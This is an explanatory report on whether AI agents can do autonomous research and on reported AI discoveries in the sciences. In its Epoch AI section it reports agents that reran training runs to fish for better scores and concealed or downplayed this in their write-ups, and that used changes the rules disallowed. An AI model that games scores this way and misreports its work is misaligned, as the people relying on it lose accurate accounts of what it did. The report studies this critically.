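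The larger limitation is that people had already done the hardest part. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches a concrete calculation only after choosing a theory, asking a good question about it and turning that question into something that can be calculated. They had also told contributors to publish any important results instead of donating them. In their experience, agents are bad at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard, and tend to propose problems that dwell on dull details. They did not measure either tendency, and they acknowledge that other physicists' experiences may differ.

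### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that leaves much more of the research to the agent. A recent paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a language model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch AI gave the same starting point to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, and asked each to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access.

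Epoch AI measured how much of SDPO's improvement the agents' methods achieved, so the agents did not have to find SDPO itself. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for instance, a new method that scored 53.5 would have achieved 35% of the improvement.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved a 35% gain. But its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from changes the task's rules did not allow. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye estimate the gain at 15%, and even that seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

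Both agents exaggerated these results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Training involves randomness, so this makes even a useless method look good. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted them. Someone who delegates research to such an agent therefore has to check all of the work, which uses up a good part of the time saved.

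GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while the study was under way. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so Epoch AI could no longer test whether they would invent something comparable. Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several discouraging experiments. Neither matched the human result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Even with the right idea, the agents had trouble making it work.

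The main weakness of the test is that it compares the agents' work with a single human method, which Epoch AI could choose only because it had succeeded. Many other researchers were presumably looking for better training methods at the time and found nothing worth publishing. A capable human team with 3,000 hours of processor time and the same instructions might well have failed too. The test shows that these agents could not produce a good new method on demand, but not that they were worse than a typical researcher.

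### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, dropped the target score. They gave an agent the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked one or more of each paper's authors to review what the agent wrote. These reviewers had spent months on the question and could spot a weak answer. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent could not look up their findings.

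One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and delegate work to copies of itself. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing for experiments, and access to the open web.

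The agents handled the engineering without help, apart from one bug in OpenClaw that the researchers had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 study collaborators who predicted the outcome had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The reviewers thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

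Even so, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personas paper got a 2 and the tables paper a 1. The agents had rejected their best ideas on very little evidence. The tables agent discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificially altered data, and then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal was possible. The agent never returned to the discarded approaches, although it had 110 hours left.

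The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, when its first test gave some basic positive results. A later experiment overturned its headline claim. David Africa, one of the reviewers, thought that each time the agent dropped a hypothesis, the next one was narrower and duller.

Throughout the work, each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although the data or the whole approach needed to change. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also ignored the NeurIPS page limit, so the conference would have rejected both papers without review.

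To check whether OpenClaw or Opus was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Sol worked with a real data set that had shifted over time or place, which was an improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It also failed to make a new contribution.

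Two papers is a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Several of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, as two of them acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. These limitations call for care in generalising, but they are unlikely to have changed the verdicts. The AI reviewers also rejected the drafts, and the objections concern specific errors that other experts can check in the released material.

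Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented results, whereas Epoch AI's study did find such behavior. The agents dropped attractive claims when experiments contradicted them, and the main agent caught five false reports from its helpers. The studies may have differed because only Epoch AI's agents had a score to improve, though the models and tasks also differed. Kirgis and colleagues could not include Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, which may also have lowered its score in Epoch AI's test.

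### Better judgement with a fixed target

The same kinds of agent do much better when someone else defines success. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the company Prime Intellect has reported that agents beat its human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 attempts by 18 models at a related task, and some attempts lasted eight days. An agent on such a task can try a change, read the score, and keep whatever works.

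There is some evidence that models use scientific judgement and not only trial and error. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems. A separate coding agent carried out the experiments for every model, which removed differences in programming skill. Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem.

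Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' scores with about 43% of the experimental computing and at roughly one-thirtieth of the cost. That is a 2.3-fold advantage in computing efficiency, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' performance had doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by computing efficiency, but only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration, when measured by final scores.

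This is hard to reconcile with the two rejected papers if judgement is a single ability. The results make more sense together if models find it easier to choose the next experiment towards a known goal than to decide what the goal should be. In TasteVal, the problem was fixed and every experiment changed a score. The paper-writing agents had no score and had to decide when a negative result was strong enough to abandon an idea. Opus 5.5 is also newer than Opus 4.8, so model improvements may explain some of the difference.

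People can supply the missing judgement and leave the rest to the model. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The study compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. Speeding up a script is also another task with a clear score.

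The slow parts of research limit how much such gains speed up a whole project. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the project goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. An AI system that does half the work 100 times as fast makes the project only about twice as fast. If it does 90% of the work at that speed, the project goes about nine times as fast.

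### Similar hypotheses from different models

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report an experiment they call the "hypothesis hivemind". They asked 12 leading models from four providers to interpret findings and to propose hypotheses freely in two fields of natural science. In both kinds of task, the models' hypotheses converged on similar ideas.

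Bisht and colleagues think the cause is a late stage of training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers human raters prefer. Raters tend to like familiar answers, and a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues found that this kind of training reduces the variety of a model's output. Someone who asks for a better battery electrolyte, the material that carries ions between the electrodes, may therefore keep getting the same few well-known families of compounds.

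The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it, because models that learned from much the same scientific literature could converge without preference training. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the same tasks to a model before and after preference training. Convergence isn't always a fault, since 12 good scientists who saw the same evidence might also agree.

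Someone who needs an unusual idea may gain little by asking a dozen chatbots instead of one, just as with asking one model repeatedly. A critic program cannot fix this, because it can only rank the hypotheses the model has already produced.

### Ignoring contrary evidence

A scientist with a poor hypothesis can still do well by noticing when an experiment contradicts it. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* covers an April 2026 study that tested whether AI agents do this. The research team, which included the materials scientists N. M. Anoop Krishnan and Kevin Jablonka, who also worked on the hivemind paper, gave agents laboratory problems such as identifying the chemicals in an unknown solution. The agents could use tools to run experiments, some simulated and some on real equipment.

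The team tested three language models, each in two agent programs. One program provided only tools, while the other also made the model explain its approach before and after using them. The researchers labelled every step of 619 attempts. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of attempts and made unsupported claims in 53%. They changed their output in response to contradictory evidence only 26% of the time.

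The 68% figure may be less serious than it sounds, because a long task gives an agent many chances to ignore evidence. An agent that has 20 chances and ignores evidence 5.5% of the time will do so at least once in about 68% of tasks. This explanation doesn't apply to the 26% figure, which concerns what the agents did with evidence that contradicted them.

The study did not include reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. Today's leading models are reasoning models, so these percentages are probably out of date for them. The agents in the rejected papers used a high level of reasoning and withdrew claims that their experiments had refuted, but they rarely changed the plan behind those claims. Newer agents may therefore accept that a particular claim is wrong and still continue a project with no prospect of success.

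Bisht and colleagues suggest that the scientific literature is partly responsible, because papers report what worked and leave out abandoned attempts. Training on papers therefore gives a model few examples of a researcher deciding to give up. They cite a 2016 experiment in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a much simpler program on unpublished failed syntheses. The program was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. This suggests that records of failure contain useful information, but it doesn't show how much they would help a chatbot.

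### Models as judges of novelty

Systems that generate thousands of ideas usually need another model to pick the good ones. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested whether models can do this for research questions. They used language models to extract 1,434 questions from 746 recent computer science papers, along with the earlier work that had prompted each question. Human judges checked 50 questions and agreed that the papers addressed all 50.

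The researchers then gave models the same earlier work and had them propose five questions in each case. Model judges rated these questions on originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in the literature. The judges gave the models' questions high marks and preferred them to the ones people had pursued, especially when they saw both together. But human experts preferred the human questions, and found many of the models' questions too narrow or too closely tied to a single earlier paper.

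Part of the models' apparent advantage comes from the scoring. A model won if the best of its five questions beat the one human question. If all six were equally good and the judge ranked them at random, the model would still win five times out of six. But random ranking does not explain why human experts disagreed so strongly with the model judges. A preference for AI writing does not seem sufficient to explain it either, because a model had also worded the human questions.

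Poor judgement of this kind does the most harm when a system uses a model to grade its own ideas. Suppose a system generates 100 ideas and keeps the one with the highest rating. If ratings and true quality are both normally distributed with correlation r, the chosen idea will be about 2.5r standard deviations better than average. That is two standard deviations when r = 0.8 and half of one when r = 0.2. When r = 0, selection is no better than picking at random, and when r is negative, it is worse. The study does not measure r for a model that ranks its own ideas, but a judge that rewards narrow questions will tend to favour the ideas that models produce too often.

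Human reviewers are unreliable as well. In two experiments described by Kirgis and colleagues, separate NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But different people tend to make different mistakes, so a second opinion helps. If the errors of 12 model judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average rating is only about as accurate as that of two independent judges.

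The models can judge better when asked a better question. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked them specifically about narrowness, the results matched the experts' views on which questions were obvious. Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewers found many real faults, but they mixed serious faults with trivial ones, so the agents treated them alike. Both papers they reviewed deserved rejection, so the study can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

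### Faults of the model and faults of the set-up

Some failures disappear when people run the same model differently. Agents that stop early can do better when software prompts them to continue. OpenAI found a larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official software, and 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history when it got too long. The lower score alone could be mistaken for a limit of the model, though it came largely from the memory settings.

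Memory loss probably also explains some of the problems with the two papers. The agents acknowledged their instructions at the start, then lost track of them over several days as the software condensed the record. The bug in OpenClaw also wiped the agent's working memory 14 times in one run and five times in the other. Reasoning effort mattered too, since trial runs with reasoning switched off produced worse literature reviews and much worse writing.

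Poor research judgement seems to come more from the models than from the software around them. It appeared with two models in two different programs, and in the run with Sol, the software restarted the agent whenever it stopped with money left. Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to redesign the set-up after the trial runs, and it made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the agents had done in their research. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ríos-García and colleagues in which the underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained differences in success, compared with 1.5% for the software around it. Those shares depend on how much the tested programs differed, so a much better program might still help.

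Newer models have improved on at least one of these weaknesses, learning from their own experience. Epoch AI had models play a complicated board game repeatedly and take notes. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve even after 30 games. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's strategy guide, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially, and did so over ten games. The two rejected papers came from Opus 4.8, so they may understate what these later models could do with the same questions.

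Models still struggle with work that has more varied standards. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on Epoch AI's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards Epoch applies to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round with six models, in which none, including the two newest, met the standard for an employee.

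## Reported discoveries in the natural sciences

AI discoveries in biology, chemistry and physics are harder to judge than theorems. Experts can't confirm them by review alone. Someone has to run an experiment, such as infecting cells, heating a powder or treating patients, and the result is often ambiguous. Companies can also announce a discovery at any stage, from an odd pattern in a database to a drug that works. Announcements tend not to separate what the system proposed from what people did and what other researchers already knew.

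### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

Cells normally copy genetic information from DNA into RNA. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy it from RNA into DNA, and biologists already use several as laboratory tools. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new system built around such an enzyme in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company had formed a research group that spring to see whether general models could speed up discoveries of this kind.

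*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that began with a single brief to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters, or groups of similar proteins. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 carried out the rest of the search. One agent planned and carried out each task while another reviewed it, and they added tasks as they went. They collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and wrote 19 reports for people to read. This took 21.5 hours and 215.6 million tokens over 949 sessions, which Anthropic's announcement rounds to 950 agents and 21 hours.

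The result that Anthropic announced came after an AI agent departed from its original line of work. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, the agent wrote that it could see a series of repeats "by eye". It then counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. In the company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that conventional software would have missed the pattern because it sorts sequences by features people specified in advance. Human experts can notice features nobody specified, but they can't read billions of sequences.

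Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the reverse transcriptase, a partner gene of unknown function, and an array of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing, also has an array of evenly spaced repeats. The cell copies the scraps of viral DNA between those repeats into short RNAs that guide a cutting protein to its target. ART has none of the genes that normally accompany a CRISPR array.

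People did all the laboratory work. They found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Other researchers had already published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. A quarter of an hour into an infection, up to 8% of that phage's RNA came from the array, which suggests that the array has a function in the phage. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what ART is for.

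Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) points out that Anthropic has described Claude's share of the work in different ways. According to the announcement, the scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the lab work, while Dario Amodei wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The preprint explains most of the difference. Nobody intervened during the search, but in the follow-up "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". People had also chosen to search a family of enzymes that had already yielded useful tools. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

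#### Finding a pattern and finding its function

The biologist Lucas Harrington objected in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. The article was somewhat more favorable to Claude, acknowledging that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring is legitimate scientific work and notable for a general-purpose chatbot. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, went further and called the work a major advance because the AI had done it mostly on its own.

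The history of CRISPR mostly supports Harrington. Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Osaka found the repeats by accident in 1987. In 2005 several groups noticed that the DNA between the repeats came from viruses, and an experiment in 2007 confirmed that the system protects bacteria. In 2012 researchers turned it into a programmable cutting tool, for which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna won a Nobel Prize. By that standard, Claude's 21 hours of work reached the equivalent of the 1987 discovery, when the function of the repeats was still unknown.

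However, repeats are easy to spot only when someone is already looking at the right stretch of DNA. The agents helped find that stretch among 200,000 candidates, which is much harder for people.

In one respect the result was close to discovery on demand, because Anthropic asked for a new system of a named type and had a candidate in less than a day. But the request was so broad that many different finds would have satisfied it. Calculating a success rate would also require following up the other 18 reports.

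#### Who saw it first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, soon said that his team had already found the system. The team had also been sharing its research with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times.

Bot Mutiny summarises Mestre's account. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, in unusually large phages known as jumbo phages, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had published nothing. Its members regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worried that the company had trained later models on this material. He later told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding", Recul reports. He does not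 accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't demonstrate that it did. He thinks the search more likely drew on much more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biologists had no access to those transcripts. It had already acknowledged that the enzyme itself was known, and Amodei said a Stanford team had earlier found a somewhat similar system. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems".

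Anthropic's denial about training is firmer than the one OpenAI gave Tristan Buckmaster after the Navier–Stokes result, but outsiders can't check either statement. The session transcripts partly support Anthropic's denial, because they show the agent working from the raw DNA. Yoon and colleagues also traced Claude's recognition of the array to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, so Claude could have spotted it without having read about it. But the transcripts can't fully explain why the agent chose to examine one enzyme more closely.

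Even if Mestre found ART first, it was new in that no one had published it. His claim matters more for how impressive the result is. If a small team of specialists had already found the pattern, an AI system that finds it in a day has saved a lot of time but has not gone beyond what people in the field could find. Mestre said he would stop using Claude altogether. Other researchers with unpublished results may do the same, whatever the truth about the training data.

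### Hypotheses that were partly in print

Google's AI co-scientist raised a similar question about prior knowledge. Google introduced it in February 2025 as a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0. Some agents propose hypotheses and others criticise them. The system then ranks the hypotheses in a tournament of simulated debates and revises the best ones. A scientist sets the goal and can comment along the way.

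José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London tested the AI co-scientist on a question they had answered but not yet published: how pieces of parasitic DNA called cf-PICIs spread between very different species of bacteria. After about a decade of work on the problem, their team had found that these parasites build their own protein shells and attach them to tails taken from various phages. Since the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, borrowing different tails lets the parasites reach different species. The co-scientist produced five hypotheses in two days and ranked this one first.

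The comparison with a decade is misleading, because the team spent much of that time on experiments, which the co-scientist did not have to do. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the system had also received a 2023 paper by the same team that already showed cf-PICIs taking tails from phages, which was a strong hint. At that time the researchers thought the parasites could take tails only from phages inside the same cell, and they later discovered that this was wrong. The co-scientist may therefore have succeeded because it ignored an assumption that had held the experts back. Penadés agreed that all the pieces had already been published and credited the system with putting them together.

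In another test, Gary Peltz of Stanford asked the co-scientist for ways to treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, and it suggested targeting three types of protein that help control which genes are active. In laboratory experiments done afterwards, drugs aimed at two of the three reduced fibrosis in lab-grown human liver tissue, while two drugs that Peltz had picked himself did not. But Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told New Scientist that the successful drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis. A system that reads the literature more thoroughly than an expert will tend to choose drugs with more evidence behind them, which are also the least surprising ones, and this could explain both observations.

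Robin, the biomedical system that read hundreds of papers in half an hour, completed more of the cycle from hypothesis to experiment and back. FutureHouse, the San Francisco non-profit that built it, described the project in May 2025. Robin read about dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina to clear away debris. People tested ten drugs it suggested on cells. Robin analysed the measurements and found that the best performer blocked an enzyme called ROCK. It then proposed an experiment on gene activity to find out why that drug worked, and suggested more drugs. One of these, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, performed well in the same test. The project took about two and a half months.

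FutureHouse made the narrow claim that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease. Zandi and colleagues had linked ROCK to macular degeneration in 2015, though mainly to the wet form, in which blood vessels grow into the retina. Laboratories also routinely add the ROCK blocker from Robin's first round when they grow retinal cells. Robin's suggestion was a sensible next step from known facts, and the experiment added evidence for it. However, the experiment tested only cells in a dish, and helping those cells clear debris may not improve patients' sight.

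### A robotic laboratory and 41 compounds

People carried out the experiments for Claude, the co-scientist and Robin. In November 2023, a team at Berkeley reported in Nature that a robotic laboratory, A-Lab, had carried out its own experiments, making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The team had chosen the targets from computer predictions of which unmade compounds would be stable. Programs trained on published recipes picked ingredients and temperatures, robot arms mixed and heated the powders, and another program identified each product from the way it scattered X-rays. If a recipe failed, the system tried a different one.

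Leeman, Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues reviewed A-Lab's products in 2024 and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They found that its automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable. The predictions also gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, although similar elements often share positions at random in real samples. Many of the supposedly new, ordered compounds were therefore probably disordered versions that chemists already knew. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley work, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better but defended A-Lab as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do.

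In an essay on his website, Uzwyshyn treats this dispute as science working properly, with the field testing a claim after publication. That is fair, but A-Lab's robots had made synthesis much faster without making identification any more reliable. A-Lab reported a success about every ten hours, and specialists then had to recheck the X-ray data by hand to find out what it had made.

### A theory of gravity without a test

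On 25 November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity, written with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. Physicists have wanted a quantum theory of gravity for decades, because the obvious way of applying quantum mechanics to gravity gives infinite answers.

According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), Chandrasekaran's theory covers gravity in empty space and gives finite results. It also reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes, including a known correction, and reduces to Einstein's equations at low energies.

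Any serious theory of quantum gravity has to pass these checks, so failing them would have ruled this one out. Passing them is weaker evidence, because string theory and loop quantum gravity also reproduce the entropy formula in some cases, and anyone who knows the formula can adjust a theory until it gives the right result. An experiment to decide between the theories would be extremely difficult, since quantum effects of gravity should become strong at energies about 10¹⁵ times higher than the Large Hadron Collider can reach. Lean could in principle confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold in nature.

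The project used about 400 million tokens, which would cost around $20,000 at the price Simon Willison used for the Navier–Stokes run. OpenAI supplied the computing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the perseverance involved, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems he thought the AI had introduced, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". Specialists had had only days to read the paper by early December, so these reactions are weak evidence of whether it is right. Chandrasekaran is an expert in the field, so without a detailed record of the sessions it is hard to say which ideas came from Astra.

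### Rentosertib and the wait for patients

Drug development usually has a decisive test, but it takes years. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within five years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine's software identified the protein TNIK as a likely cause of the scarring, and its generative models then helped chemists design rentosertib to block it. Biologists already knew of TNIK, mainly from cancer research, but targeting it in this disease was new.

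| Period | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2021 | Choice of target and design of the molecule, about 18 months |
| 2021 to 2022 | First tests in healthy volunteers |
| 2023 to 2024 | Phase 2a trial with 71 patients |
| September 2026 | First patient in a Phase 3 trial |
| About 2029 to 2030 | Possible approval, if things go well |

The whole path would take ten or eleven years, and the part Insilico's AI accelerated took a year and a half. If a future model could identify the target and design the molecule instantly, it would shorten the path by only about 15%. It might help more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. BIO, an industry group, found that only about 58% of the drugs that entered Phase 3 between 2011 and 2020 reached an application for approval, and about 8% of those entering Phase 1 eventually won approval. Fewer failures would mean more drugs for the same money,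 but each would still have to go through trials.

Trials also need to be large, because patients vary so much. In Phase 2a, the 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while the 17 on placebo lost 20.3. This is encouraging, but groups that small can easily differ by chance. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial needs about

n = 16 × (σ/d)²

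patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, where σ is the standard deviation between patients. With 18 patients per group, a trial can only reliably detect differences of about 0.94σ, which is very large for a drug. To detect a difference half that size, it needs 72. A model can calculate all this before the trial begins, but it can't work out from existing data how the next 72 patients will respond.

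### Slow, costly and noisy tests

Most laboratory experiments are much quicker than clinical trials but have similar problems on a smaller scale. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) observes that each biomedical test is slow and expensive and, unlike a proof check, gives only part of the answer.

If Anthropic's scientists purify the ART enzyme, add some RNA and see no DNA, they will have only a partial answer. The enzyme may be inactive in nature too, or it may need its partner protein, a different RNA, or conditions that exist only inside an infected cell. Testing each explanation requires another experiment, and the scientists can't design the later ones properly until they have seen the earlier results. A thousand agents can suggest explanations in an hour, but the scientists would still need to run those experiments.

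Developers can have a model attempt millions of mathematical problems and reward each correct answer within minutes. But if the reward for a hypothesis about a disease arrives two years later, and may be wrong because of noise, the model learns very little from it.

In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn that a large number of hypotheses could hinder science if nobody can verify them reliably. Cheap tests will help only if very few wrong answers pass them, and models aren't yet very good at choosing which proposals justify an expensive test.

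### Quick tests and automated laboratories

Some results in biology can be checked much faster than others. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast, and describes a life sciences task that comes fairly close to that speed, the design of binders. A binder is a small protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target, as many drugs do. A laboratory can make a proposed binder and measure whether it attaches without first understanding a disease.

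In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had designed working binders for 14 of 15 protein targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that people wrote a long prompt and then left the models to work alone. Claude chose where on each target to bind, ran existing open-source design programs and screened the candidates. Outside laboratories tested the results. In one version of the experiment, Claude could use up to 12,500 hours on powerful graphics chips within a 48-hour session, equivalent to about 260 chips running continuously.

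This is closer to discovery on demand than anything else in the natural sciences so far. Anthropic named the targets in advance, included the failure in its results, and had someone else do the measurements. But a new binder is a useful part with a clear specification, and rarely a fundamental result. A drug developer would still have to find out whether it is safe and whether blocking the target helps anyone.

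Automated laboratories could let AI models propose and test ideas in more areas of biology and chemistry. In February 2026, OpenAI and the company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a laboratory run largely by robots. The model proposed mixtures for producing a protein without living cells, the robots tested them, and the model used the results to propose the next round. After more than 36,000 reactions, the cost of producing the protein was 40% below the previous best. No human team would want to run that many reactions by hand, and even a noisy measurement becomes useful when a robot can easily repeat it. The laboratory also records all failures, which published papers mostly leave out.

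However, the model only had to improve a single number, a kind of optimisation AI already does well. A-Lab had the harder task of recognising an unfamiliar compound, and it struggled with it. Investors are betting that this will improve. Former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers started Periodic Labs in 2025 with $300 million to pair AI with robotic materials laboratories.

Robots can shorten the time between experiments, run many at once and work through the night, but they can't make cells divide or a disease progress faster. Pulmonary fibrosis trials commonly follow patients for a year, because doctors need to know whether a drug protects the lungs for that long.

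## Systems built for one scientific field compared with general models

Some AI systems already answer scientific questions on demand, as long as the questions have the form their developers chose. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and Google DeepMind's weather model predicts the paths of hurricanes, both quickly and with a known error rate. Neither can prove a theorem or suggest an experiment. To build such a system, developers need data, a precisely defined task and a way to check answers, and these requirements also limit the questions it can answer.

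### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Laboratories have measured these shapes since the late 1950s, using X-ray crystallography and other methods that Jedlička describes as labour-intensive. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. When DeepMind trained it, a public database held about 170,000 measured structures.

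1. AlphaFold searches large databases for similar sequences, mostly from other species.
2. It looks for positions in the chain that tend to change together. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes to fit. Paired changes therefore suggest that the two are close together.
3. A neural network combines these clues with what it learned from the measured structures, and repeatedly refines an estimate of how the parts of the chain are arranged.
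4. Another part of the network converts this estimate into atomic coordinates and gives each amino acid a confidence score.

AlphaFold 2's predictions can be checked against measured protein structures. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP hand out sequences whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100. One organiser informally considered a score of about 90 competitive with a laboratory measurement.

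AlphaFold 2 users can submit a protein sequence but can't ask which protein causes a disease. The system often predicts nearly the same shape for a healthy protein and a mutant that fails to fold, probably because it learned from proteins that had folded. Google DeepMind has released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Few of them would count as a fundamental result individually, but the system that produced them was one, and people designed it.

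### A weather model in the 2026 hurricane season

In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) began training their weather model on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to early 2018, with one snapshot every six hours, or about 57,000 in total. Each snapshot gives wind, temperature, humidity and other quantities at about a million places on the globe and at 13 levels of the atmosphere. They later added records of past storms so that the model would learn to predict a cyclone's position and strength directly.

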